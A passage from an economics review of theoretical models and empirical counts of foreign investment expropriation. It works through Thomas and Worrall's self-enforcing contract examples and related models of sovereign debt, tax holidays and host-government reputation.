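which is highest when x is 4/12.483, or about 0.320. Five is also the right number of years, because the host's value is then 0.488 in the fifth year and 0.543 in the sixth, on either side of the 0.5 that protects efficient investment. Repeating the calculation with four or six years gives a starting value that contradicts the assumed number.

| Year | Investment | Output | Payment to host | Host's value | Firm's value |
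|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 | 2.117 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.356 | 0 | 0.356 | 2.110 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.396 | 0 | 0.396 | 2.090 |
| 4 | 0.193 | 0.440 | 0 | 0.440 | 2.057 |
| 5 | 0.239 | 0.488 | 0 | 0.488 | 2.011 |
| 6 onwards | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.054 | 0.543 | 1.957 |

In each of the first five years, the host is indifferent between expropriating and keeping to the plan. In year one, for example, it could take 0.320, but it would give up future payments worth 0.9 × 0.356 = 0.320. The late payments could follow a slightly different schedule without changing the plan's initial value to either side. If the firm paid 0.038 in year five and 0.05 a year afterwards, the host's value would level off at 0.5 and the firm's at 2.0.

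Investment starts low partly because the firm sets the terms. A firm willing to pay the host 0.05 every year from the beginning could invest 0.25 immediately. That plan would be worth 2.5 in total, with 0.5 going to the host and 2.0 to the firm. The growing path is worth only 2.437 in total, but the firm gets 2.117 of it. Thomas and Worrall let the firm choose the starting point, which is a reasonable assumption if the firm has all the bargaining power or if there are more projects than firms able to carry them out. A host that could insist at entry on a plan worth 0.5 to it would get efficient investment in the first year.

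Still, the underlying cause is that the host cannot commit to not seizing the investment. If it could, this firm would invest 0.25 at once, pay the host nothing and keep the whole 2.5. The host gets the 0.320 because it is able to seize. In the one-year plant example, that ability hurt the host instead, because the two sides had already agreed to give it 20.

Investment can become efficient only if the host's discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. The most the host can receive is the entire surplus each year, √I − I, which is worth (√I − I)/(1 − δ). This must be at least the output √I, which requires √I ≤ δ, and √I is 0.5 when investment is efficient.

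The long run is different when there is less patience. At a discount factor of 0.4, investment cannot rise above 0.16. The firm's best plan is to invest 0.020 in the first year, 0.128 in the second and 0.16 from then on. The firm pays the host nothing in the first year and 0.197 in the second. After that the host takes the entire surplus. The firm has earned all its profit in the first two years and keeps investing only because it breaks even.

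Thomas and Worrall prove that the pattern in these numbers holds generally. Investment never falls from one year to the next, and it settles either at the efficient level or at the highest level that the two conditions allow. The plan's value to the host never falls either, while its value to the firm declines.

### Good years and bad years

When output is uncertain, the host is most tempted to seize in years of high output. Thomas and Worrall give an example in which each year is good or bad with equal probability. A bad year yields nothing, and a good year yields four times the square root of investment, so efficient investment is 1. The discount factor is 7/8, above the 2/3 that efficiency requires in this case.

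The firm starts by investing about 0.26. In a bad year the host has nothing to seize, so the firm has no need to offer it more, and investment stays at 0.26 until the first good year. Output in that year is 2.03. To stop the host from taking it, the firm has to raise the plan's value to the host from 1.81 to 2.32, because seven-eighths of 2.32 is 2.03. Once the host has that much more to lose, the firm can invest 0.43. A second good year raises investment to 0.70, and a third raises it to 1.

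Promises accumulate in this way because the firm must keep the ones it made in good years even if bad years follow, which Thomas and Worrall call a ratchet effect. A firm could instead share a windfall immediately. *Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen, 2010) mentions a proposal by Engel and Fischer (2008) for contracts that give the host a larger share of revenue when prices are high. Chile's 1969 tax rule for high copper prices worked the same way. In the model, the host is indifferent to risk and does not mind whether it receives the money now or later, so the firm prefers to pay later and use the debt to protect more investment.

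A poor country may well be averse to risk. When Thomas and Worrall assume a risk-averse host, it may receive something from the start, and its payment can fall after a bad year, although its expected payment never falls. Investment still rises over time, provided the host is not too averse to risk.

King (1988) also gives a reason to doubt the link between high output and high later payments. He argued that governments stay in office by keeping income growing steadily, which would make them want more revenue from a foreign firm when times are bad. According to Thomas and Worrall, he found some support in tax data from bauxite mining in Jamaica. They treat the matter as an empirical question, which evidence from one mineral in one country does not settle.

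### A bargain that shifts without a broken promise

In Vernon's account, the host government revises the terms after the firm has sunk its money. In this model, the terms shift towards the host on a schedule that both sides accepted before the first investment, and neither side breaks the agreement. The shift does not depend on a large, durable plant, because capital depreciates fully each year. A rising host share, like the one Vernon recorded for Chilean copper, is therefore poor evidence of bad faith by itself. One would need to know what the parties expected at the beginning to tell a breach from an agreed schedule.

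Thomas and Worrall conclude that the obsolescing bargain applies to manufacturing too, and that any opposing forces there would have to be strong to overcome it. Kobrin's study of manufacturing subsidiaries found no built-in tendency toward it. The two findings can be reconciled because the model holds technology fixed, while the firms that kept their power in Kobrin's data often had technology that kept changing. Kobrin also measured ownership shares, but a host's income from a subsidiary can rise each year even if the foreign parent wholly owns it.

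The model offers one explanation of why governments grant tax holidays, charging new foreign investors little or no tax in their first years. Economists have proposed others. In Doyle and van Wijnbergen (1984), the cost of setting up ties the firm to the country, which lets the government raise taxes afterwards. Bond and Samuelson (1986) saw the holiday as a signal that a country is productive. A productive country can forgo early taxes because it will recover them later, whereas the same later taxes would drive firms out of an unproductive one. Schnitzer suggests that a government may be able to make credible promises for a few years but cannot bind its successors, so it concentrates the tax relief in those early years.

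These explanations differ over how long a holiday should last. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the length depends on how the project turns out, and a run of bad years prolongs it. Governments usually fix the length of actual holidays in advance, which fits Schnitzer's account better. She cites a survey by Caves that found an average of about five years in developing countries. The square-root example also has five years without payment, but this is a coincidence, because a different discount factor would give a different number.

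Firms sometimes hold investment back so that they have something left to offer. Thomas and Worrall cite Moran's evidence that chemical and petrochemical companies split their projects into more stages than engineering or cost would justify, so that they could propose new investments when a host pressed them. They also mention Imperial Oil's Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada, which the company cancelled in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced the National Energy Program, and later resumed in six stages. One executive said the company wanted to make sure "the incentives are still there". Staging also lets a company wait for news about oil prices, so the case shows a firm holding back investment to keep its leverage more clearly than it confirms the rising path in the model.

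### Withdrawing the managers

A firm can withhold management as well as future capital. In *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (*Economic Journal*, 1984), Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz consider a single period in which the firm brings both capital and management. The host can seize the capital, which consists of plant, equipment and stocks. If it does, the firm withdraws its technical knowledge, organisation and access to foreign markets, which make up management. No other foreigner can replace that management.

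The host compares its income under the agreement with what the seized capital would produce under its own managers. Suppose a plant costs 100 and would produce 150 with foreign managers but only 40 without them. The host will leave the plant alone for any payment of at least 40, and the firm can pay this and still cover its costs. If local managers could produce 60, the host would demand at least 60, leaving the firm with 90 at most, so it would not build. The firm will build only if local managers could produce no more than 50, which is the plant's output under foreign managers minus its cost.

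A host with more managers of its own may therefore attract less foreign capital, and its national income may even fall. When firms can vary the size of the investment, they stop investing before seizure becomes worthwhile for the host. The marginal return on capital is then higher in the host country than on world markets, and the shortage of capital hurts local workers but benefits local owners of capital.

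Whether a penalty for seizure helps the host depends on competition among firms. Suppose again that local managers could get 60 from the plant, but the host would now face a penalty of 20 for seizing it. Seizure is worth only 40 to the host, so the plant becomes possible, and firms competing for the site would bid the payment up to 50. The penalty raises the host's income from zero to 50, although nobody ever imposes it. A firm without competitors would instead pay the host less because of the penalty. If local managers could get 40, it would pay 40 without the penalty and 20 with it. The host in the square-root example also faces a single firm, and it likewise gains from its power to seize.

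Eaton and Gersovitz leave out the loss of later investment for simplicity. They consider this reasonable for a host that discounts the future heavily, or one whose government changes too often to acquire a reputation. Their threat, recalling the managers, therefore works where Thomas and Worrall's threat of withholding future investment is weakest. But it works only if the host must choose whether to seize while the managers' work is still unfinished, an assumption Thomas and Worrall call "rather forced". In their own model the output is already finished when the host chooses, so recalling the managers would not reduce it.

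No seizures occur in either basic model, because firms foresee what would provoke one and avoid it. Eaton and Gersovitz obtain seizures in a version where the number of capable managers the host will have becomes known only after the firm has invested. If there turn out to be many, the host seizes the investment, and firms invest knowing that this may happen. Observed expropriations are therefore compatible with careful investors, but require something the investors could not predict.

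### Control over a plant that already exists

Schnitzer studies a firm that invests only once, in a plant that never wears out, so the firm has no later capital to withhold. Each year it decides whether to run the plant fully or to shift production abroad and leave the plant partly idle. The host country then sets a tax that can take everything the plant has earned there.

Suppose the plant costs 300, both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, and returns begin a year after the investment. A fully used plant earns 60 a year in the host country. If the firm shifts production, the plant earns 20 a year there and the firm gains 10 elsewhere. If the host takes the whole 60 in one year, the firm shifts production and the host gets 20 in every later year, for a present value of 240. A tax of 24 a year has the same present value, so the host will accept 24 or more. The firm needs about 33.3 a year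 to recover its 300, so it can pay at most about 26.7. An agreement is therefore possible at any annual tax between 24 and 26.7.

This protection fails if the firm cannot hurt the host enough. If the partly idle plant still earned 45, the host would need at least 46.5 a year to refrain from seizing the full return, and the firm could not pay that. It also fails if the firm can leave too easily. If production abroad gained the firm 38 instead of 10, the firm would stay only if it kept at least 38 of the 60, leaving the host no more than 22. The host needs 24, so it would take everything at the first opportunity. This happens even though the two sides together earn 60 when the plant runs fully and only 58 when the firm shifts production.

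A firm therefore needs a threat that it can carry out without losing too much, but would prefer not to. Schnitzer finds that the firm may even build a larger plant than is efficient, because the extra return from full operation gives it more to share with the host and makes its promise to stay in the country believable. In Thomas and Worrall's model, by contrast, the firm may invest too little but never too much. It earns nothing if it stops investing, so it has no alternative attractive enough to undermine its promises.

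The models also differ on how risk affects the firm, because the host decides whether to seize at different times. In one version of Eaton and Gersovitz, it decides before it knows what the output will be worth. A cautious host is then less willing to take over a risky project, so more risk protects the firm. In Schnitzer's model, the host decides after the return has come in. The firm has to deter seizure in the best years and cannot fully recover the cost in the worst, when there is nothing to tax, so more risk makes investment harder to protect. Her model seems closer to the case of a government that sees the copper price rise when a mine is already running.

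Schnitzer's model is about creeping expropriation. The host can tax away the return but cannot take over the plant, so the firm always keeps the right to leave it idle. If a host sends in its own managers, the firm loses that control, and its protection then depends on whether those managers can run the plant.

### What the host must go on needing

All these models treat the host as one decision-maker, as Christensen points out. But a president who orders a seizure may leave office within two years, while the country may lose investment for decades. Suppose a president discounts at 0.9, has an 80 per cent chance of still being in office next year, and cares only about money that arrives during the presidency, so that the effective discount factor is 0.72. In the square-root example, constant payments that protect efficient investment would then have to rise from 0.05 to 0.14 a year, out of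 a surplus of 0.25. Delaying payments would also work less well, because the president would give little weight to money that a successor is likely to receive.

Thomas and Worrall also assume that a single firm makes every investment, so the firm that suffers a seizure is the one that withholds capital afterwards. Eaton and Gersovitz's earlier dynamic model, from 1983, relied on many small investors who stay away from a country with a bad record. Schnitzer notes that, as Eaton and Gersovitz themselves pointed out, direct investments vary so much that a maker of car parts may not treat the seizure of a bank as evidence about its own prospects. If new investors ignore the record, the host loses only the capital that the expropriated firm would have supplied.

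An assumption about technology matters more than either of these. Thomas and Worrall assume that the host needs new capital every year, because capital wears out within the year, and that it cannot produce without the investor, because it cannot run the project itself even with some investment in place. They note that a less efficient local alternative would only add a term to the host's gain from expropriation.

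The assumption matters because it means past investment gives the firm no protection. If the firm in the square-root example announces in year six that this year's investment is its last, the host takes the output, worth 0.5, because it expects no further payments. The firm invested 0.82 over the five earlier years, but the host has already had the use of that capital, which no longer exists. The firm was safe in year five only because the host still expected to gain from capital the firm had yet to supply.

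The host would also lose only its own share of the future gains by driving the firm away, so only that share deters it. In year six the project will generate a surplus worth 2.5, but the host expects to receive only 0.54 of it. Even a firm that supplies something enormously valuable has little protection if it keeps nearly all of the value.

Thomas and Worrall had manufacturing in mind, and the Mexican car plants, which relied on their parent companies for new models, come fairly close to their assumption. Chile's copper mines were much further from it. The ore and the equipment were already there, and the American companies could still withhold little more than expansion and help with selling the metal.

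## When the threat to withhold capital fails in theory

In Thomas and Worrall's basic model, capital wears out within a year, the host cannot produce alone, a firm whose output has been seized never comes back, and the host cannot save what it takes. Each of these assumptions favors the investor by making the threat to stop investing stronger than it might really be. The square-root example can show how much each one matters. In that example, the efficient investment is 0.25 a year, which produces 0.5. The yearly surplus is therefore 0.25, which is worth 2.5 in total at a discount factor of 0.9.

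### Capital that lasts

A mine or a factory works for decades. Thomas and Worrall allow for this in an extension where a fixed fraction of the capital stock wears out each year and new investment adds to the rest. A host that seizes then gets this year's output and whatever remains of the plant. If D is the value of both together, the host keeps to the plan when

t + δV′ ≥ D

where t is again this year's payment to the host and V′ is the value to it of the rest of the plan.

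Suppose a sixth of the capital stock wears out each year. A unit of capital that costs 1 today leaves five-sixths of a unit next year, which is worth 0.75 today, so using it for a year costs 0.25. With square-root output, the efficient stock is 4, and it produces 2 a year. The capital costs 1 a year to use, so the surplus is 1 a year, or 10 in total.

How much D exceeds this year's output depends on what the host can do with the plant. If the host can neither run nor sell the equipment, D equals this year's output of 2, and the firm has to promise the host a fifth of the total surplus, the same fraction as when capital lasted a year. If the host can sell the equipment at its full value, D rises by 3.33 to 5.33, and the firm must promise the host 5.33 of the total surplus of 10 to protect an efficient plant from the start.

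A host that can run the plant is even harder to satisfy. If its engineers are as good as the firm's but it cannot replace anything that wears out, output falls from 2 to 1.83 in the first year after the seizure and to about 1.39 after four years. The whole stream, including the output seized, is worth about 11.2, more than the project's entire surplus. A firm could not promise the host that much and still recover the cost of a full-sized plant, so it would have to start with a smaller one and build it up.

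Durable capital also weakens the firm's own threat to leave. Before it builds, the firm will reject any plan that gives the host more than 10. Once the stock of 4 is in place, the firm loses it by leaving, so it will stay as long as its receipts cover the 0.67 a year needed for replacement. The host could then take as much as 1.33 a year, worth 13.3. This is the shift in power that Vernon described, and here a large, durable plant does cause it.

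Thomas and Worrall find that the capital stock still rises over time until it reaches the efficient level or the highest level the two sides can sustain. Growth is slow here because there is no enforceable contract, although economists often attribute such slow growth to the cost of adjusting quickly. The firm's leverage now comes from replacing worn-out capital and adding new capital. It supplies a sixth of the stock each year, rather than all of it as in the one-year case, and the first year of a boycott reduces the host's output by less than a tenth. A host that expects a large expansion has more to lose, which is why Chile's copper companies could bargain over enlarging their mines in 1955.

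### A host that can produce alone

Go back to capital that lasts one year, and suppose that after a seizure the host could run the project itself from the following year. Let W be what that would be worth to the host at the start of that year. The size of W decides whether any agreement is possible. The host now keeps to the plan if

t + δV′ ≥ r + δW

where r is this year's output. At efficient investment the right side is 0.5 + 0.9W. The project is worth 2.5 in total, so the investor can keep at most 2 − 0.9W.

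| What the host could earn alone (W) | Least the investor must promise it | Most the investor can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| 2.0 | 2.30 | 0.20 |

These figures are for a firm that invests efficiently from the first year. A firm that starts smaller can sometimes keep a little more, such as the 2.117 it kept when W was zero.

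At a W of about 2.22, efficient investment leaves the investor nothing. Smaller investments survive slightly longer, because they leave less to seize. If the firm invests I every year, the project is worth 10(√I − I), and the host must receive at least √I + 0.9W. The investor keeps the difference:

9√I − 10I − 0.9W

The first two terms are the firm's profit under the earlier constant plan, and that profit was at most 2.025. The investor's share is therefore negative at every level of investment once W exceeds 2.25. Varying investment from year to year does not help, because in this model a workable plan exists only if a constant one does.

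The investor is shut out before the host becomes its equal. At a W of 2.4, the host would produce slightly less alone than the two would together, so both could gain from a deal. But no deal holds, because the host cannot credibly promise not to seize the next year's output.

A more general version of the calculation shows where the investor's share comes from. Let S be what the project will be worth to both sides together from next year on. Once this year's output is in the warehouse, they have r + δS to divide, and the host will not accept less than r + δW. The investor can therefore keep at most

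δ(S − W)

In the square-root example with W at zero, this is 2.25, and subtracting the 0.25 that the firm invested at the start of the year gives the 2 in the table. What the firm supplied in earlier years affects the expression only by raising W. If the investor has nothing further to supply, the host can do as well alone as the two can together, so S equals W and the investor gets nothing, however much it once contributed.

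The result is the same whether W comes from the host's own engineers or from a rival investor waiting to take over. W can also change over time. A firm that trains local managers or hands over its designs permanently raises W, which reduces what the firm can keep in every later year.

The threat to withhold capital can fail now even if the host will need the firm for many more years. Suppose both sides know that the host will be able to do without the firm in year twenty, whatever happens before then. The firm then never invests, for the same reason as in a project with a known end date. If the year is uncertain, the firm can still invest, because each year brings only some chance that the host will stop needing it. That chance has the same effect as a lower discount factor.

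### A new deal after a seizure

In the basic model, the firm stays away forever once the host has seized its output. But a year later the two sides could still create a surplus worth 2.5 by working together, and both get nothing if they refuse to deal. The firm would then want to offer new terms despite its threat, and a host that expects this has less to fear. A punishment is renegotiation-proof if, when the time comes to carry it out, there is no new deal that both sides would prefer.

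Thomas and Worrall look for the harshest punishment of this kind. It turns out to be the plan that the firm likes best. The firm will not agree to replace that plan, since any other is worse for it, and anything that gives the host less would also give the firm less. The worst a host can expect after a seizure is therefore that the firm comes back and starts again on its own favourite terms. If those terms are worth m to the host, it keeps to the plan when

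t + δV′ ≥ r + δm

This is the condition for a host that can produce alone, with a fresh start in place of independence. The complication is that m depends on itself. A better fresh start makes seizure more attractive, so the firm must promise more in any deal, including the fresh start. In the square-root example, the two are consistent when

m = δ / [2(1 − δ)(1 + 2δ)]

which is about 1.607 at a discount factor of 0.9.

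| | Firm never returns | Firm comes back with a new deal |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the first year | 0.103 | 0.026 |
| Years before investment is efficient | 5 | 2 |
| Value to the host at the start | 0.320 | 1.607 |
| Value to the firm at the start | 2.117 | 0.754 |

The firm loses almost two-thirds of its profit only because it cannot commit to withholding capital after an expropriation. It begins with a tiny investment, which makes expropriating and starting over less attractive to the host, and then expands quickly.

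Renegotiation also means that efficient investment requires a more patient host. Protecting the investment requires a promise worth 0.5 + δm, but the whole project is worth only 0.25/(1 − δ). With the value of m above, the project is worth enough to cover the promise only if δ² is at least 0.5. The discount factor must therefore be at least about 0.71, compared with 0.5 under a permanent boycott.

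More patience does not restore the firm's position. As the discount factor approaches 1, the smallest plan the host will ever face becomes worth 1/6 a year to the host, out of a surplus of 1/4. A very patient host therefore gets at least about two-thirds of the surplus, even though the firm sets the terms. Under a permanent boycott, a firm could leave such a host with almost nothing.

Thomas and Worrall's solution meets two definitions of a renegotiation-proof agreement. They suspected that it also meets the strongest definition they considered, but could not prove it. A firm that operates in many countries may also have a reason to refuse a profitable new deal in one of them if the other governments are watching. The model leaves this out because it treats each project separately.

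### A host that can save what it takes

Lenders to a government, like foreign investors, can threaten to withhold future capital. *Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff 1988, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1989) argued that this threat by itself gives a country no reason to repay, because a country that stops repaying can save the money abroad and use those savings instead of new loans.

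Suppose a country owes 100 at 5 per cent interest and its debt will never rise above that amount. The loan agreement requires it to pay 25 at the end of this year, which would reduce the debt to 80. Next year it could borrow another 16, which, with interest, would bring the debt back to 100. If the country defaults instead, it can put 20 of the 25 in a foreign bank and spend the other 5. Next year the deposit will have grown to 21, so the country can withdraw the 16 it would have borrowed and again have 5 to spare.

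The country can continue like this indefinitely, because the deposit always equals the gap between 100 and the debt the country would have had, and so never runs out. Each year the country is better off by 5. Lenders can work this out in advance, so they refuse to lend. The argument requires debt to have a maximum, and it must have one because nobody can owe more than the value of everything they will ever produce. For a growing economy, Bulow and Rogoff replace the fixed sum with the highest ratio of debt to the value of future output.

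Loans also help a country through bad harvests and falls in export prices, which a plain bank deposit does less well. Bulow and Rogoff answer that a defaulter can buy insurance. A foreign insurer that has already received the premium does not need to trust the country, and courts in the insurer's country can make the insurer pay claims.

On this view, lending depends on the power to hurt a defaulter directly, for instance by disrupting its trade or seizing its assets abroad. If lenders could impose losses of 3 a year, the country could borrow about 60 at 5 per cent interest, and a perfect repayment record would not raise that sum. Bulow and Rogoff also concluded that "debts which are forgiven will be forgotten", meaning that a country need not fear for its reputation if lenders agree to cancel part of what it owes.

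The historical evidence is suggestive. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, a companion paper, cites two studies from 1987 which found that past repayment had little bearing on a country's ability to borrow, while the volume of its trade and the size of its economy did matter. But most defaulters had to settle with their old creditors before they could borrow again, which fits legal pressure better than default without consequences.

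The theoretical result has limits too, several of which Bulow and Rogoff discuss. Default might set off a trade war. Lenders may know less than the government about its finances, in which case the proof does not apply directly. And if changing lenders is costly, the country will repay up to that cost to keep the ones it has. This cap on repayment is the same as the investor's maximum of δ(S − W), because in both cases the outsider can keep no more than the host would lose by replacing it.

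Thomas and Worrall think the argument mostly does not apply to direct investment, because the foreign firm supplies technology and expertise as well as capital. A government cannot save up knowledge of how to run a chemical plant the way it can save money it seizes. Their reply holds only as long as the host cannot buy that expertise elsewhere. If it can, the firm's protection depends on the price. In the square-root example, an engineering company might offer to build and run the plant for a yearly fee, paid in advance. The host has seized 0.5, which covers next year's investment of 0.25 and a modest fee. If the fee is 0.01, the value to the host of running the project this way, W, is 2.4, so the original investor is shut out. If the fee is 0.1, W is 1.5 and the investor can keep up to 0.65.

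### Seizing a factory compared with defaulting on a loan

*Direct Investment: A Doubtful Alternative to International Debt* (Cole and English 1992) models long-lived foreign capital in a small developing country whose production is subject to random shocks. In the model, the country may seize the capital out of desperation or opportunism, depending on its preferences. The paper followed the debt crisis of the 1980s, which had made direct investment look like a safer way to finance poor countries.

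Tomz and Wright (2008) use this distinction to explain why governments may be tempted to default and to expropriate at different times. An ordinary loan requires the same payment in good years and bad. Leaders value the money most in a recession, when tax revenue is low and more people need help, so they are most tempted to default then. But a foreign factory's profits may fall in the same recession, which leaves the government less to take.

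Defaulting on a loan payment of 60 saves a government 60 in any year, so default is most tempting in the worst years, when the government needs money most. A foreign factory, however, might earn 100 in a boom and 40 in a slump. The government has more reason to seize it in the slump, out of desperation, only if it values each dollar in the slump more than two and a half times as much as in the boom. Otherwise the greater danger is opportunistic seizure in the boom. Thomas and Worrall's basic model contains only the opportunistic motive, because its host values a dollar equally in every year.

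Cole and English also find that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, more investment makes expropriation less likely. In the basic model, by contrast, each extra unit of investment adds to the output that the host could take. If Cole and English are right, each foreign investor makes the others safer, but a small investor has no reason to take that benefit into account. They therefore find that many small investors acting separately may not choose the best level of investment. A single large firm would at least consider its own effect on the risk.

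### When investors do not know how far to trust the host

The discussion so far assumes that the investor knows exactly what the host would gain and lose by breaking its word. In practice, a government knows more than a foreign company about its own legal exposure or how badly it needs cash. In Li's (2026) model in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, a party with unusually good reasons to keep a promise cannot benefit from them if nobody else can see them.

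In Li's main example, a borrower offers an investor an interest rate. The investor decides how much to invest, and the borrower then either repays with interest or defaults. After a default, a court gives the investor the borrower's endowment, whose value only the borrower knew. A borrower with a large endowment has more to lose, so is easier to trust. Suppose 80 per cent of borrowers are strong, with endowments above 0.3, and the rest are weak, with endowments of 0.1. Each borrower gains twice the amount invested.

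In one possible outcome, every borrower offers 50 per cent interest and the investor, allowing for defaults, puts in 0.2. Strong borrowers repay 0.3 and gain 0.1, while weak borrowers default, lose their 0.1, and gain 0.3. But a strong borrower could instead offer slightly less than 20 per cent. If the investor were certain of repayment, it would still put in almost 0.2, and the strong borrower would gain nearly 0.16.

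A weak borrower would not want to copy this offer of a slightly smaller loan at a lower interest rate. It never pays the interest, so it would gain nothing from the lower rate and would have slightly less money to keep when it defaults. The investor should therefore conclude that only a strong borrower would make the offer. This way of interpreting unexpected offers, called the Intuitive Criterion (Cho and Kreps, 1987), rules out the equilibrium in which some borrowers repay and others default.

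In the only outcome that survives, every borrower offers the terms that a weak borrower could be trusted to keep. Here that means interest of about 9 per cent and a gain of about 0.083, so even strong borrowers end up with less than the 0.1 they had before. By trying to stand out, they destroy the earlier arrangement. The cheap terms they hoped for do not last either, because a weak borrower could profitably copy any offer that brought in more money than its own.

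Li proves this for a broad class of contracts, including ones where breaking a promise wastes resources, as when a government agency pays a fine that does not go to its unpaid supplier. The proportion of weak types does not affect the result, even if it is only one borrower in a thousand. Information helps only if it rules out the worst type. Under a credit rating with several grades, each borrower gets the terms suited to the weakest member of its grade. If investors can refuse to deal, and the weakest type's terms are poor enough, the market may close.

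This would mean that a host state privately determined to honour contracts attracts no extra investment. But the model covers a single transaction, whereas Thomas and Worrall's host is protecting a stream of later ones. Li notes that earlier studies of repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion, and suggests that the difference comes from either the repetition or the way those studies chose among possible outcomes. Another reason for caution is that the odds of a bad government don't affect the model's result, though few investors would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of one as a certainty.

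*Taxing Capital to Protect It* (Lukyanov and Ly, 2026) presents a model in which reputation can build up. One part of the state sets taxes on labour and capital to pay for fixed public spending. Another part, the executive, may then seize some of the remaining capital income. Some executives always respect the tax code, while opportunists comply only if their reputation is worth more to them than what they could take.

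A higher tax on capital can then make investors better off. If a project earns 100 and the tax is 20, the executive can seize up to 80. An opportunist whose reputation is worth 70 seizes the 80, so an investor who thinks that half of all executives are opportunists expects to receive 40. If the tax is 40, only 60 is left to seize, which is less than the reputation is worth, so the opportunist seizes nothing and the investor gets 60 for certain.

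Lukyanov and Ly study smaller changes than this, starting where an opportunist is indifferent and complies some of the time. They consider raising the capital tax and using the money to cut the labour tax. If the starting point is stable and raising either tax would still increase revenue, this makes compliance more likely whenever the labour tax rate is below a threshold. If a 1 per cent rise in take-home pay increases the supply of labour by 0.5 per cent, the threshold is two-thirds, so most real tax systems would qualify.

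More compliance does not always mean more investment, because the investor keeps its return more often but the return is smaller after tax. Compliance also improves an executive's reputation less as it becomes more common. If 40 per cent of executives are trustworthy and the opportunists comply half the time, a public that sees compliance will put the chance that the executive is trustworthy at 57 per cent. If the opportunists always comply, the public learns nothing from compliance and its estimate stays at 40 per cent. This weaker effect on reputation limits how much income can safely be left within the executive's reach. When all of the after-tax return is exposed to expropriation, investment rises only if a 1 per cent improvement in reputation raises the value of that reputation to an opportunist by less than 1 per cent.

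To stop opportunists from ever seizing capital income, the state must keep the income exposed to seizure no larger than the present value of their reputation. If that value is 30 and half of after-tax capital income is exposed, total after-tax capital income can be at most 60. This limits how much capital the country can protect, and the limit is higher if the executive is more patient or starts with a better reputation.

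The result assumes that the executive cannot touch tax receipts once they are in a public account, a division of powers that many host states lack. If the executive could take the receipts too, collecting them early would not protect anyone. The result also assumes that the executive can take only a year's income from the project. Lukyanov and Ly warn against applying their theorem to a government that can seize the plant itself, because a tax on income does little to reduce the value of a mine.

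## How often states have expropriated, and when

No seizures occur in Thomas and Worrall's basic model, but governments have seized well over a thousand foreign firms since 1960. Several researchers have measured these seizures. Some count firms, some count acts of expropriation, and some estimate the value that investors lost, so their figures are easy to misread when compared.

### Firms, acts and values

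Kobrin found that governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. Thomas and Worrall put the book value of those firms at 4.4 per cent of the foreign-owned stock in the expropriating countries at the end of 1976, or 3.3 per cent without agriculture. That stock includes the seized assets.

Such a percentage depends heavily on the year in which the stock is measured. If governments seized 5 out of a stock of 50 in 1965, they took 10 per cent. If foreign firms then invested another 50 by 1976, the same seizures come to only 5 per cent of the total. Kobrin's figure may therefore understate the risk to firms already operating in the 1960s. It probably overstates the risk across the developing world, because it leaves out countries that seized nothing.

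Firms also differ greatly in size, so Kobrin used a second unit, the act of expropriation. *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries* (Kennedy, 1992) defines an act as the forced divestment of any number of firms in one narrowly defined industry, in one country, in one year. Kennedy illustrates the problem with counting firms by pointing out that Anaconda's Chilean copper business can't be equated with 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka. Counting acts only partly solves this problem, because taking 233 estates in a single year counts as one act, while taking one estate a year for three years counts as three.

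Neither unit includes tax increases, and some recorded acts cost the investor little. Williams pointed out in *Oxford Economic Papers* in 1975 that nationalisation may hurt a foreign firm less than punitive taxation, particularly if the firm receives full compensation and a contract to keep managing the business. Kennedy mentions analysts who argued that expropriation in Morocco never really took place, because the former owners kept effective control.

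The value of investors' losses would be a better measure than the number of acts, but it is hard to obtain. GAO's *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a study by the US Congress's audit office, called it "virtually impossible" to get meaningful and complete figures even for American companies. Hajzler and Rosborough (2016), in *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, note that companies often keep these amounts confidential. They also report that Hajzler compared the number of acts with the value of seized assets in investors' arbitration claims and found broadly the same pattern across industries and years. So although the number of acts is a poor guide to how much governments take, it is a reasonable guide to when and where they seize property.

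### Williams's estimate and the weight of Cuba

Williams estimated the value of expropriated assets, and later economists have reported two different results from his work. Thomas and Worrall cite him for the claim that governments expropriated nearly 20 per cent of all foreign assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972. Cole and English, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cite him for a figure of about 11 per cent of direct investment made in the same period.

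Cuba probably explains most of the gap. Thomas and Worrall note that it accounted for most of the higher figure, and Fidel Castro's government took over foreign property there in 1960. Suppose foreigners owned assets worth 100 in developing countries, including 10 in Cuba, and that Cuba took all 10 while other governments took another 10. The rate is 20 per cent with Cuba and about 11 per cent (10 out of 90) without it. The example fits only roughly, because it gives Cuba half of the losses. If Cuba's share was clearly larger, the rate without it would be lower than 11 per cent.

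The lower figure may instead cover only investment that firms made after 1956, while the higher one also covers what they already owned. That would also exclude much of the foreign property in Cuba, since companies had built it earlier. On either reading, the 20 per cent figure includes Cuba's exceptionally sweeping revolution, and 11 per cent is closer to what investors faced elsewhere.

These figures look less alarming as annual risks. Losing 20 per cent of a fixed stock over seventeen years means losing about 1.3 per cent of what remains each year. The annual loss is about 0.7 per cent for the 11 per cent figure and under 0.3 per cent for Kobrin's 4.4 per cent. An investor with a 1.3 per cent chance each year of losing everything would need a return roughly 1.3 percentage points higher to compensate, which many mines could provide. But the seizures were heavily concentrated, so no investor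 faced the average risk.

### The governments that took most of it

Kennedy counted 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985 in the 79 developing countries he studied. More than 300 political regimes held power in those countries during that time, and 28 of them committed 374 of the acts, or over 62 per cent. Those 28 regimes averaged about 13 acts each, while the others averaged fewer than one.

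Kennedy called these 28 governments mass expropriators because they seized foreign businesses in every major sector, from banking and natural resources to services and manufacturing. Kobrin had instead set the threshold at 15 acts of expropriation by one country over twenty years. Kennedy objected that this threshold was arbitrary, since it excluded a country with 13 acts. He also argued that regimes make policy, so a count by country can mix the acts of a radical government with those of its cautious successor.

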